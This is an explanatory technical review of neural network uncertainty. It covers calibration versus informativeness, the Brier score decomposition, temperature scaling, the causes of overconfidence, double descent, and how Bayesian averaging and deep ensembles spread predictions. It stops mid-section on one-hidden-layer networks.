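# Calibration and informativeness of neural network uncertainty under misspecification, distribution shift and noisy labels

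## What is the difference between a calibrated prediction and an informative one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An algorithm trains the network by changing its parameters step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples, such as photographs labeled with the object each one shows. Many networks output probabilities along with an answer. A network that sorts X-rays might give pneumonia a probability of 0.8 on one image and 0.1 on the next. The probabilities that a network gives to the possible answers for one input are its predictive distribution.

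Such probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% turn out to be right. They are informative if they differ between inputs in ways that match real differences in outcome. Neither property implies the other. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which days they will need an umbrella. Weather forecasters developed much of the vocabulary and mathematics for this problem from the 1950s on, and machine learning researchers later adopted both.

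### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier, which picks one of K classes, first computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Softmax exponentiates the network's scores, which makes them positive, and divides each by their total so that they sum to 1. With two classes and scores of 2.2 and 0, it gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its answer, but the formula doesn't ensure that it matches how often such answers are correct. Doubling both scores raises the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99, though the input and the answer are unchanged.

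A regression network predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. In a common design it has two outputs, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a bell curve, and the central 90% interval then runs from $\mu - 1.645\sigma$ to $\mu + 1.645\sigma$. A mean of 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C gives an interval from about 16.7°C to 23.3°C. Such intervals are calibrated if nine in ten of them contain the outcome. (Other methods output a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability.)

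### What calibration leaves out

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration of a classifier by the condition

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test set can check this at every value of p. Testers therefore sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence and compare two averages within each group. If group m holds $n_m$ of the n predictions, with accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

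$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

A network with 95% confidence and 85% accuracy in every group has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10%. ECE depends somewhat on how the tester groups the predictions.

This condition concerns only the top answer. A stricter one, distribution calibration, requires that among all inputs given the same full predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Even this condition guarantees little. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) give two very different predictors that satisfy it. One outputs the true probabilities for each input, and the other always outputs the base rate, which is the overall frequency of each answer. The constant predictor satisfies the condition because all inputs fall into a single group, where the outcomes occur at the base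 rate by definition.

Methods used in practice can come close to the constant predictor. *On the Energy Distribution of the Galactic Center Excess' Sources* (2025), an astrophysics paper, warns that a method can look well calibrated when its output reflects only the general properties of a collection of datasets and nothing about the particular dataset it is given.

Sharpness is a separate property that describes how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. For a classifier, *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) measures it by entropy, which is highest when all answers have equal probability. For intervals, the natural measure is width. A prediction that spreads over many answers or a wide range is diffuse. Computing sharpness requires no test labels, so sharpness alone is not evidence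 that a prediction is good. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) compared three models that predict the Curie temperature, above which a magnetic material loses its permanent magnetism. The sharpest was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, but its poor calibration undermined that advantage.

### Scoring both at once

For a yes/no question, let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let p be the stated probability of yes. The two standard scores over N questions are

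$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

The Brier score and the log score are both penalties, so lower is better. Both are also proper scoring rules, meaning the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The Brier penalty for one prediction never exceeds 1, while the log penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Classifiers are usually trained on the log score, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood.

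In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that answer separately for calibration and informativeness. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets it out for a forecaster who uses K distinct probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_K$. Suppose the forecaster states $P_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, the answer is yes on a fraction $f_k$ of those, and the base rate is $\bar{o}$. Then

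$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term is a penalty for miscalibration. It is zero when every stated probability equals the observed frequency of the outcome among the cases given that probability. Resolution, the forecasters' term for informativeness, grows as the outcome frequencies for different forecasts move away from the base rate, and it lowers the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes and equals the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate.

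Suppose three forecasters predict the answers to the same yes-or-no questions, and half the answers are yes. Forecaster A always gives yes a probability of 0.5. Forecaster B divides the questions into two equal groups and gives yes a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, which match the actual frequencies. Forecaster C finds the same two groups but gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

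| Forecaster | Reliability (penalty) | Resolution | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B: 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.325 | 0 |
| C: 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.0981 | 0.470 | 0.09 |

A is calibrated but uninformative, and it has an ECE of zero, the same as B. C is miscalibrated and has the worst ECE of the three, but it is as informative as B because the two have identical resolution. C's forecasts are much sharper than B's, but this adds no information. C keeps about 95% of B's advantage over A on the Brier score, but only about 61% on the log score, which heavily penalizes the one case in ten where a 99% forecast is wrong.

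How much C's overconfidence matters depends on what people do with the forecasts. Suppose that taking a precaution incurs a loss of 0.3, and that going without it when the answer is yes incurs a loss of 1. Taking the precaution then makes sense whenever the stated probability exceeds 0.3. Someone who relies on A takes it every time, for a loss of 0.3 per case. Someone who relies on B or C takes it only for the high group, for an average loss of 0.2. Now suppose the precaution incurs a loss of only 0.05. Users of A and B take it every time and lose 0.05 per case. A user of C sees 0.01 for the low group, skips the precaution there, and loses 0.075 on average, which is worse than with A. Simeone gives the general rule that if a predictor is calibrated, acting on its probabilities at face value is the best policy, on average, among all those that use only its output. Even the best policy based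 on A's output is a poor one, however, and the guarantee does not apply to C because C is not calibrated.

Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve for telling right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. All three forecasters score 0.5, no better than chance, because each gives the same confidence to all its answers. B's forecasts help a reader choose between yes and no, but they don't help the reader tell which of those choices are more likely to be wrong.

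*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that every proper score, not just the Brier score, decomposes into calibration error and refinement, which combines Murphy's resolution and uncertainty terms. Refinement includes grouping loss, the score lost because inputs given the same probability have different true probabilities.

### What recalibration can repair

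In Siegert's account of the decomposition, replacing each stated probability with the frequency that followed it lowers the Brier score by exactly the reliability term. The resolution is the corrected forecasts' remaining advantage over the constant base rate. Miscalibration is therefore easier to correct than low resolution. Zhu and Ebert, of the weather research centres NCEP and CAWCR, state as a principle that statistical correction can always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution.

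For neural networks the most familiar correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, with every class's probability approaching 1/K as T grows, and a temperature below 1 sharpens it. The engineer picks the T with the best log score on labelled examples held back from training and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. Since dividing the scores by T never changes which one is largest, accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

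Dividing forecaster C's scores by a single temperature, 2.09, turns C into B. In a two-class softmax, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 4.60 between the scores, and 0.9 to a gap of about 2.20. No temperature changes forecaster A's predictions, because the gap between its scores is zero and stays zero after division.

For this repair, Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the cases on which people will use the network. Adjusting a single number also corrects only an error that is consistent across predictions. Kuleshov and Deshpande illustrate this limit with a time-series forecasting network whose 90% intervals miss half the points. One remedy is to relabel the network's 99% intervals as 90% intervals everywhere, which then contain nine in ten points. Kuleshov and Deshpande's own method accounts for how the error varies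 with the forecast. It leaves narrow intervals alone and widens wide ones, so it reaches 90% coverage with narrower intervals overall than relabeling does.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasters should maximise the sharpness of their predictive distributions subject to calibration. Choosing the narrower of two calibrated intervals is an example of this principle.

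They motivated it with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round drew a number μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. In weather terms, μ is the current state of the atmosphere. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the correct curve. A "climatological" forecaster always issues a curve with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of outcomes across all rounds. An "unfocused" forecaster sees μ but issues an equal mixture of the correct curve and a copy shifted up or down at random.

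| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | Continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Width separates the three, as does the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score that adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. Coverage does not separate them, nor does the usual graphical check, a histogram of where each outcome falls within its predictive distribution. The histogram was essentially flat for all three, as it should be for perfect forecasts.

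For yes/no forecasts, Murphy's formula shows why the principle works. If a forecaster is calibrated, each frequency $f_k$ equals the stated probability $P_k$, so the resolution term is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the base rate. Probabilities nearer to 0 and 1 then mean higher resolution, which makes sharpness a fair measure of informativeness. Sharpness is not a fair measure for an uncalibrated forecaster such as C.

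Gneiting and colleagues offered the full principle as a conjecture and proved a limited form of it. They showed that if a forecaster always issues the same distribution, and its coverage is right at every level, its variance is at least the average variance of the true distributions. But they also constructed forecasters who pass the same coverage test over two rounds of unequal difficulty with a smaller total variance than the true distributions. How well the principle protects against false precision therefore depends on how strict the calibration test is.

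*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that strict calibration is also harder for an informative forecaster to achieve. A forecaster that always gives the same probability has to match only one frequency. Each additional distinct probability adds another frequency to match, with fewer cases from which to estimate it. A developer who looks only at calibration error may therefore prefer the less informative model.

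### Where the spread comes from

A diffuse prediction may reflect chance in the outcome, as with a fair coin. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. The prediction may also reflect epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the division is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the input features. For example, a forecaster with a barometer can predict some of the changes in weather that look like chance to a forecaster without one.

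Epistemic uncertainty matters a lot for neural networks because so many are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and usually more parameters than examples. Many different parameter settings can then fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on new inputs.

Bayesian inference keeps all of these settings and gives each a weight. It begins with a prior, which is a distribution over the parameters before any data. It multiplies the prior weight of each setting by the likelihood, the probability which that setting gives to the training data, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The outcome is the posterior. To predict the answer y for a new input x, the method averages the predictions of all parameter settings w, weighted by the posterior given the training data D:

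$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

If the posterior is wide and its settings give different predictions for x, the average can be diffuse even when each prediction is sharp. Researchers can compute the integral exactly only for the simplest networks, so they approximate it for the rest.

Deep ensembles take a more direct route, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) put forward as a non-Bayesian alternative. The engineer trains several networks separately, each from different random starting parameters and with a proper scoring rule as the target, and averages their predictions. Five networks is a common number. In regression, if network m gives the mean $\mu_m$ and the variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the M means, the variance of the combined prediction is

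$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar{\mu})^2$$

The average of the networks' variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement among their means represents epistemic uncertainty. For classifiers, the averaged probability does not separate the two. If two networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5.

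Textbook Bayesian averaging assumes that some setting of the parameters describes how the data arose. A model is misspecified when no setting does. For example, if we fit a straight line to a curved relationship, more data will narrow the posterior around the best available line but won't remove the error of using a line. Simeone explains that assumptions about the form of a model reduce the amount of data it needs, but risk a bias that no amount of data removes.

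Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a hospital may adopt an X-ray classifier trained at another hospital, which had different machines and healthier patients. Good calibration at the first hospital, with or without temperature scaling, does not guarantee good calibration at the second.

Label noise means that some recorded labels differ from the true ones. Suppose annotators of a yes/no task flip one label in ten at random, and the true label for a certain kind of image is always yes. Then 90% of those images will be labeled yes. A network that perfectly reproduces the recorded frequencies will give each image of that kind a 0.9 probability of yes, although the true probability is 1.

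## Does having more parameters than data make a network overconfident?

Extra parameters make overconfidence possible, but the degree of overconfidence also depends heavily on how the network is trained. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes/no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested much larger networks and found most of them miscalibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) typically between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%.

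Guo and colleagues suspected that capacity, roughly the range of patterns a network can fit, was a cause of overconfidence. When they added layers to a network design or made its layers wider, it made fewer errors but had a higher ECE. ECE also rose when they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They wrote that they could not claim any of these factors as the cause.

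Four years later the pattern looked weaker. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of the newest families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Some current image models are even underconfident. Within most families the larger models still had a slightly higher ECE, but neither size nor the amount of data used for initial training explained the differences between families. One network had an ECE of 1.85% whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million.

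Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, though they did not isolate its effect experimentally. The small trends they found within families also warrant some caution, because in one family the relationship between ECE and error rate changed direction depending on how many groups they used to compute ECE.

### Why confidence keeps growing after the labels are fitted

For a training example with a yes/no answer, let the margin m be the score of the recorded answer minus the score of the other answer. The cross-entropy, or log score, penalty for that example is then

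$$\text{penalty} = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

The penalty falls as the margin m grows but never reaches zero. Suppose a network has enough parameters to rank the recorded answer first on every training example, so that every margin is positive. Doubling all its scores then lowers the penalty on every example, and doubling them again lowers it further. Training can therefore keep pushing confidence towards 100% without changing any of the network's answers. A smaller network that gets some training examples wrong has negative margins on those examples, and larger scores increase their penalties, which limits how confident the network becomes.

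Increasing the margin during training can make predictions worse on new inputs whose outcomes involve chance. If the right answer is yes 90% of the time, a margin of 2.2 in favour of yes gives the correct probability, and the average penalty is 0.325. If training doubles the margin to 4.4, the predicted probability rises to 98.8%. The penalty on a training example labelled yes drops from 0.105 to 0.012, but the average penalty on new inputs rises to 0.452.

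Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its log score on test images got worse while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for logistic regression, which is in effect a one-layer network. The model computes a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$, and converts it to a probability of yes with the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Wu and colleagues assumed that the labels come from such a model, with some randomness, and that there are more parameters than examples. If training runs forever, the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. The expected log score on new data becomes infinite, and the average squared gap between stated and true probability stays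 above a fixed positive number.

That squared gap is a stricter measure than ECE, since a forecaster who always states the base rate would fail it.

### What holds confidence down

Stopping training early is one remedy. Wu and colleagues proved that, in the same logistic regression problems, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows if training stops at the right time. That time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

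Regularisation, which means anything that discourages extreme fits, can have a similar effect. An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. The weights stop growing once further growth would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the original loss. Wu and colleagues showed that stopping early and adding an L2 penalty lead to related weights, but their general bound is loose. It allows the two weight vectors to differ in length by a factor of about 3.4 and in direction by up to 45 degrees. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

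Another approach changes the labels. In mixup, the engineer blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportions. If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog, the cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of 0.7, so larger scores no longer always pay. (Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the recorded label to the others, works on the same principle.)

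These methods can make predictions less informative, because the training that inflates a network's confidence may also improve its ability to distinguish inputs. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked both effects in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, by splitting the log score into calibration error and refinement error, which is lower for more informative predictions. The two errors reached their minimums at different points in training, and stopping at the best log score minimized neither.

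A simple model in the same paper shows why the two can separate. Two classes form overlapping bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, and a linear classifier tells them apart. Let a be the classifier's "expertise", which depends only on the direction of its weights, and let c be its "confidence level", which depends on their length. For an input at position t along the classifier's direction, in suitable units,

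$$\text{stated probability} = \sigma(c\,t) \qquad \text{actual frequency} = \sigma(a\,t)$$

The classifier is calibrated when c equals a. With a = 2 and c = 4, only 75% of the inputs to which it gives a 90% probability of yes are yes. Refinement error depends only on a. Temperature scaling changes c, so in this model it removes the calibration error without changing the refinement error.

Berta and colleagues therefore recommend using the log score *after* temperature scaling to decide when to stop training, then correcting the confidence at the end. This lowered the test log score in their image experiments and on most of the tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. The results on smaller datasets were noisy.

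### Overconfidence with plenty of data

A network can be overconfident without fitting every training label. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied unregularised logistic regression with far more examples than parameters. Each input consists of d independent draws from a normal distribution, and the labels come from a true logistic model with weights $w_\star$, so the fitted model is correctly specified.

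They let the dimension d and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed, small ratio. For every stated probability p between 0.5 and 1, the model is then overconfident, and for small ratios

$$p - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{stated } p) \approx C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

Ten times as much data reduces the overconfidence to about a tenth, but the model is still overconfident. Classical statistics does not predict this because it keeps d fixed while n grows, and in that limit overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely.

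The cause is estimation error. Each of the d fitted weights is slightly wrong, and the errors together turn the fitted vector $\hat{w}$ away from $w_\star$ and make it longer. If θ is the angle between the two vectors and Z is a standard bell-curve variable, the actual frequency of yes among inputs given probability p is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert \hat{w}\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_\star\rVert \sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

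The first term shrinks the stated score, because part of the fitted vector's length is noise and its direction is off. The second term accounts for everything in the input that the fitted vector misses. If the true vector has length 1, and the fitted one has length 1.3 and is 32 degrees off, then only about 66% of the inputs given a 75% probability of yes turn out to be yes.

Simulations with d = 100 matched the theory closely, even with only four examples per dimension. Bai and colleagues also ran logistic regression on five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. The model was overconfident on the real labels and even more overconfident on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, where misspecification cannot be the cause.

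However, the proof relies on the sigmoid flattening out as scores increase. Bai and colleagues constructed another function that steepens at first, and with it the fitted model is slightly underconfident. This happened only for stated probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51, so it has little practical importance.

### Separating parameters from dimension

In logistic regression each input dimension comes with one parameter, so d/n measures both the size of the model and the difficulty of the problem. We therefore can't tell from Bai and colleagues' results whether overconfidence increases because the model has more parameters or because the problem is harder. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects with the random features model in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*.

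This is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. That layer turns an input of d numbers into p features, and training adjusts only the p weights in the last layer, so researchers can add parameters without changing the data. Clarté and colleagues drew inputs from a Gaussian distribution and labels from a logistic rule based on the original inputs. The labels were noisy enough that even someone who knew the true probabilities would get 33.2% of them wrong. They used two training examples per input dimension (n = 2d) and varied p/n, the ratio of parameters to training examples. They derived exact formulas for the limit where n, p and d grow in fixed proportion, and checked them against simulations with d = 200.

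They compared four ways to turn the features into a probability:

- The *empirical risk* classifier is ordinary logistic regression on the features with an L2 penalty. It uses a single set of weights.
- The *Bayes-optimal* classifier averages over all last-layer weights using the true rule behind the labels. Nobody has that rule in practice, so it serves as a benchmark for the best achievable prediction.
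- The *empirical Bayes* classifier also averages over a posterior, but with an assumed prior and likelihood. It can set the strength of its prior by maximising the evidence, which is the probability that the model as a whole gives to the training labels.
- The *Laplace* classifier starts from the empirical risk solution and approximates the posterior with a bell curve around it, wider where the training loss is flatter.

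For calibration they looked at the inputs to which a classifier f gives a particular probability of yes, mostly 0.75, and compared it with the average true probability $f_\star$:

$$\Delta_{0.75} = 0.75 - \mathbb{E}\left[f_\star(x) \mid f(x) = 0.75\right]$$

A positive value means overconfidence. At 0.25, inputs given 75% are yes only half the time, and the stated probability is worthless.

| Classifier and tuning | Test error as parameters are added | Calibration at 0.75 |
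|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk, penalty near zero | Falls, peaks, falls again | Overconfident, worst at the peak |
| Empirical risk, penalty tuned for accuracy | Falls steadily | Overconfident, still with a peak |
| Empirical risk, penalty tuned for log score | Slightly higher than when tuned for accuracy | Crosses from over- to underconfident |
| Empirical Bayes, evidence maximised | Almost the same as when tuned for log score | Close to zero throughout |

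The rise and second fall in test error is called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before a 2019 paper made it widely known. Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough parameters to fit every training label. Few settings of the weights fit them all at that point, and label noise largely determines which ones do. In the model of Clarté and colleagues, with almost no penalty, overconfidence also peaks there, and $\Delta_{0.75}$ reaches its worst value of 0.25.

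Past the threshold, adding parameters reduces overconfidence, the opposite of what d/n scaling suggests. This is probably because extra features let the network separate the training examples by a wider margin, so it can fit them with smaller weights. The reduction presumably needs at least a small penalty or a limit on training time, because Wu and colleagues' theorem implies that the weights of an overparameterised logistic regression otherwise grow forever.

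Choosing the penalty to maximize accuracy removes the peak in test error but not the peak in calibration error. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, so tuning for it doesn't correct the size of the scores. Averaging doesn't help either, since empirical Bayes with the same penalty has almost exactly the same test error and is also overconfident. The log score does depend on the size of the scores, and tuning for it gives better probabilities, but the classifier still drifts from overconfidence to underconfidence as parameters are added.

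Maximising the evidence works best, and it needs no held-out data. But the test favours this method, because the true weights are drawn from a Gaussian, as its prior assumes, and the labels come from a nearly logistic rule. Sampling from the posterior can also take a great deal of computation in a large network. The Laplace approximation takes less, but it is always less confident than the empirical risk classifier it starts from. This helps when that classifier is overconfident, but makes a well-calibrated one underconfident.

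### What calibration at 0.75 misses

A classifier can be right on average about the inputs to which it assigns 75% and still assign the same probability to very different cases. Suppose two classifiers each assign 75% to 100 inputs. The Bayes-optimal prediction is 75% on all of the first classifier's inputs, but it is 95% on half of the second's and 55% on the other half. Both classifiers are calibrated at this level because the optimal predictions average 75% in each case, but the second does not make a distinction that the training data could have supported.

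Clarté and colleagues measure this with the variance of the Bayes-optimal prediction $f_{\text{bo}}$ among inputs with the same stated probability:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(f_{\text{bo}}(x) \mid f(x) = 0.75\right)$$

In the example, this measure is 0 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second. It is similar to grouping loss, but uses the best achievable prediction instead of the true probability.

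In this model, classifiers with worse calibration often have lower variance. The formulas suggest that this is because calibration depends on both the length and the direction of the weight vector, while the variance, measured before the sigmoid converts scores to probabilities, depends only on the direction. Tuning the penalty for accuracy finds the best direction and ignores length, which gives low variance and poor calibration. Tuning it for the log score accepts a worse direction to get a better length, because a single penalty controls both.

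Temperature scaling largely removes this conflict because it adjusts the length separately from the direction. After Clarté and colleagues applied it to the accuracy-tuned classifier, calibration at 0.75 was off by only about 0.1 percentage points. That classifier also had a lower test error and a lower variance than the one tuned for the log score. Berta and colleagues later recommended essentially the same procedure for real networks. Temperature scaling also removed the calibration peak at the interpolation threshold, but the variance still rose there because changing the temperature cannot correct errors that noise causes in the direction.

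### From the solvable model to real networks

The random features model's biggest omission is feature learning. Real networks adjust all their layers, and much of their accuracy comes from the features they learn. Clarté and colleagues acknowledge this, along with their assumption that inputs are Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption worries them less because mathematicians have proved, for several kinds of features, that a Gaussian model with the same averages and correlations gives the same results in high dimension. That this also holds for the features of trained networks was still a conjecture.

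The 2025 theory from Wu and colleagues and from Berta and colleagues leaves this gap open because both analyse linear models with fixed features. Wu and colleagues add an analysis of the course of training, and Berta and colleagues add an exact account of how calibration and refinement separate.

The calibration peak may be hard to find in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent in test error generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, possibly because ordinary training already includes early stopping and similar regularization. The peak is therefore a poor guide to how a particular large network will behave. The distinction between the length and the direction of the weights seems more likely to carry over to large networks, since Berta and colleagues found that calibration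 and refinement also separate in networks that learn their features.

Experiments on artificial data provide another way to check calibration, because the true probabilities are known. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes, 2025) tested four neural network methods and two other Bayesian methods on a yes/no problem with overlapping classes, and found all six well calibrated on inputs like the training data. So networks that learn their own features are not always overconfident. But the problem had only two input dimensions, which makes d/n tiny for any reasonable training set, so Bai and colleagues' result would predict little overconfidence anyway.

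## Why can averaging over many networks spread predictions without adding knowledge?

When several settings of the parameters fit the training data equally well, they have the same relative weights in the posterior as in the prior. An overparameterised network can have infinitely many such settings. This is harmless if they all compute the same function. Otherwise, their predictions differ on some inputs, and the prior determines by how much.

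### A regression with a missing direction

A model with only two weights is enough to show the harmful case. It predicts a quantity y from two inputs:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \text{noise}$$

The noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose all 100 training points have $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. We learn a little about $w_1$ from each point but nothing about $w_2$, because the model multiplies $w_2$ by zero every time.

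Bayes' rule has an exact solution here. The precision of a weight is 1 divided by its variance. Both precisions start at 1, and each training point adds 1 to the precision of $w_1$ and 0 to that of $w_2$. The posterior variances are therefore 1/101 and 1, and at a test point $(x_1, x_2)$ the weights contribute this much variance to the prediction:

$$\frac{x_1^2}{101} + x_2^2$$

| Test point | Prior variance | Variance from the weights | 90% interval for y, including noise |
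|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 | mean ± 1.65 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 9.01 | mean ± 5.20 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 36.01 | mean ± 10.01 |

At (1, 3), the prior on $w_2$ contributes 9 of the 9.01 in variance. Raising the prior variance to 4 increases that 9 to 36 with the same data. The predicted mean is the same at (1, 0) and (1, 3) because the posterior mean of $w_2$ is still zero.

The spread is right only if the prior is right. Suppose the prior for $w_2$ has a standard deviation of 1, but the true $w_2$ has a standard deviation of 3 across many problems of this kind. Then only about 43% of the 90% intervals at (1, 3) contain the outcome. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, practically all of them do, and the intervals are about three times as wide as necessary. Neither more training points with $x_2 = 0$ nor held-back examples from the same source can reveal either error, so the usual recalibration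 doesn't help.

In a classifier, this kind of spread pulls the averaged probability towards 50%. A score of 2.2 in favour of yes gives a probability of 90%. If the score instead has a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 9, the average probability is about 74%, and with a variance of 36 it is about 64%. This happens even if the case is easy. The extra spread correlates with distance from the training data, so it can be a useful warning, but its size is an assumption.

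A single noisy observation at (1, 3) would cut the variance there from 9.01 to 0.90, which a million more observations at (1, 0) could not do. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a more extreme example to criticise the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. A hidden coin flip determines every label in one region of inputs, but all the training data come from another region, where the labels are unrelated coin flips. More of this data never reduces the uncertainty about the first region, but one label from there removes all of it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that requires a different source of data.

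A small overlap between the regions helps only if the dataset is large enough. If one training example in 10,000 comes from the missing region, a dataset of 1,000 will usually contain none.

In a deep ensemble, by contrast, the variance in the missing direction depends on how the members are initialized and trained. Without weight decay, each member keeps the $w_2$ it started with, because changing $w_2$ does not affect the training loss. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble's variance at (1, 3) is about 0.09. If the standard deviation is 1, the variance is about 9, which matches the Bayesian answer only because the scale of the starting values happens to equal that of the prior. With weight decay and enough training, every member's $w_2$ goes to zero and the members agree completely. Young proves more generally that, for models that fit their training data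 exactly, the ensemble variance is the squared scale of the starting values times the squared length of the part of the test input that lies in untrained directions. In experiments, this formula had a median relative error of 1.9%.

### Uncertain weights, certain predictions

The harmless case arises when different weights compute the same function. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses it for networks with one hidden layer of M neurons:

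$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \max(0,\; u_m^\top x)$$

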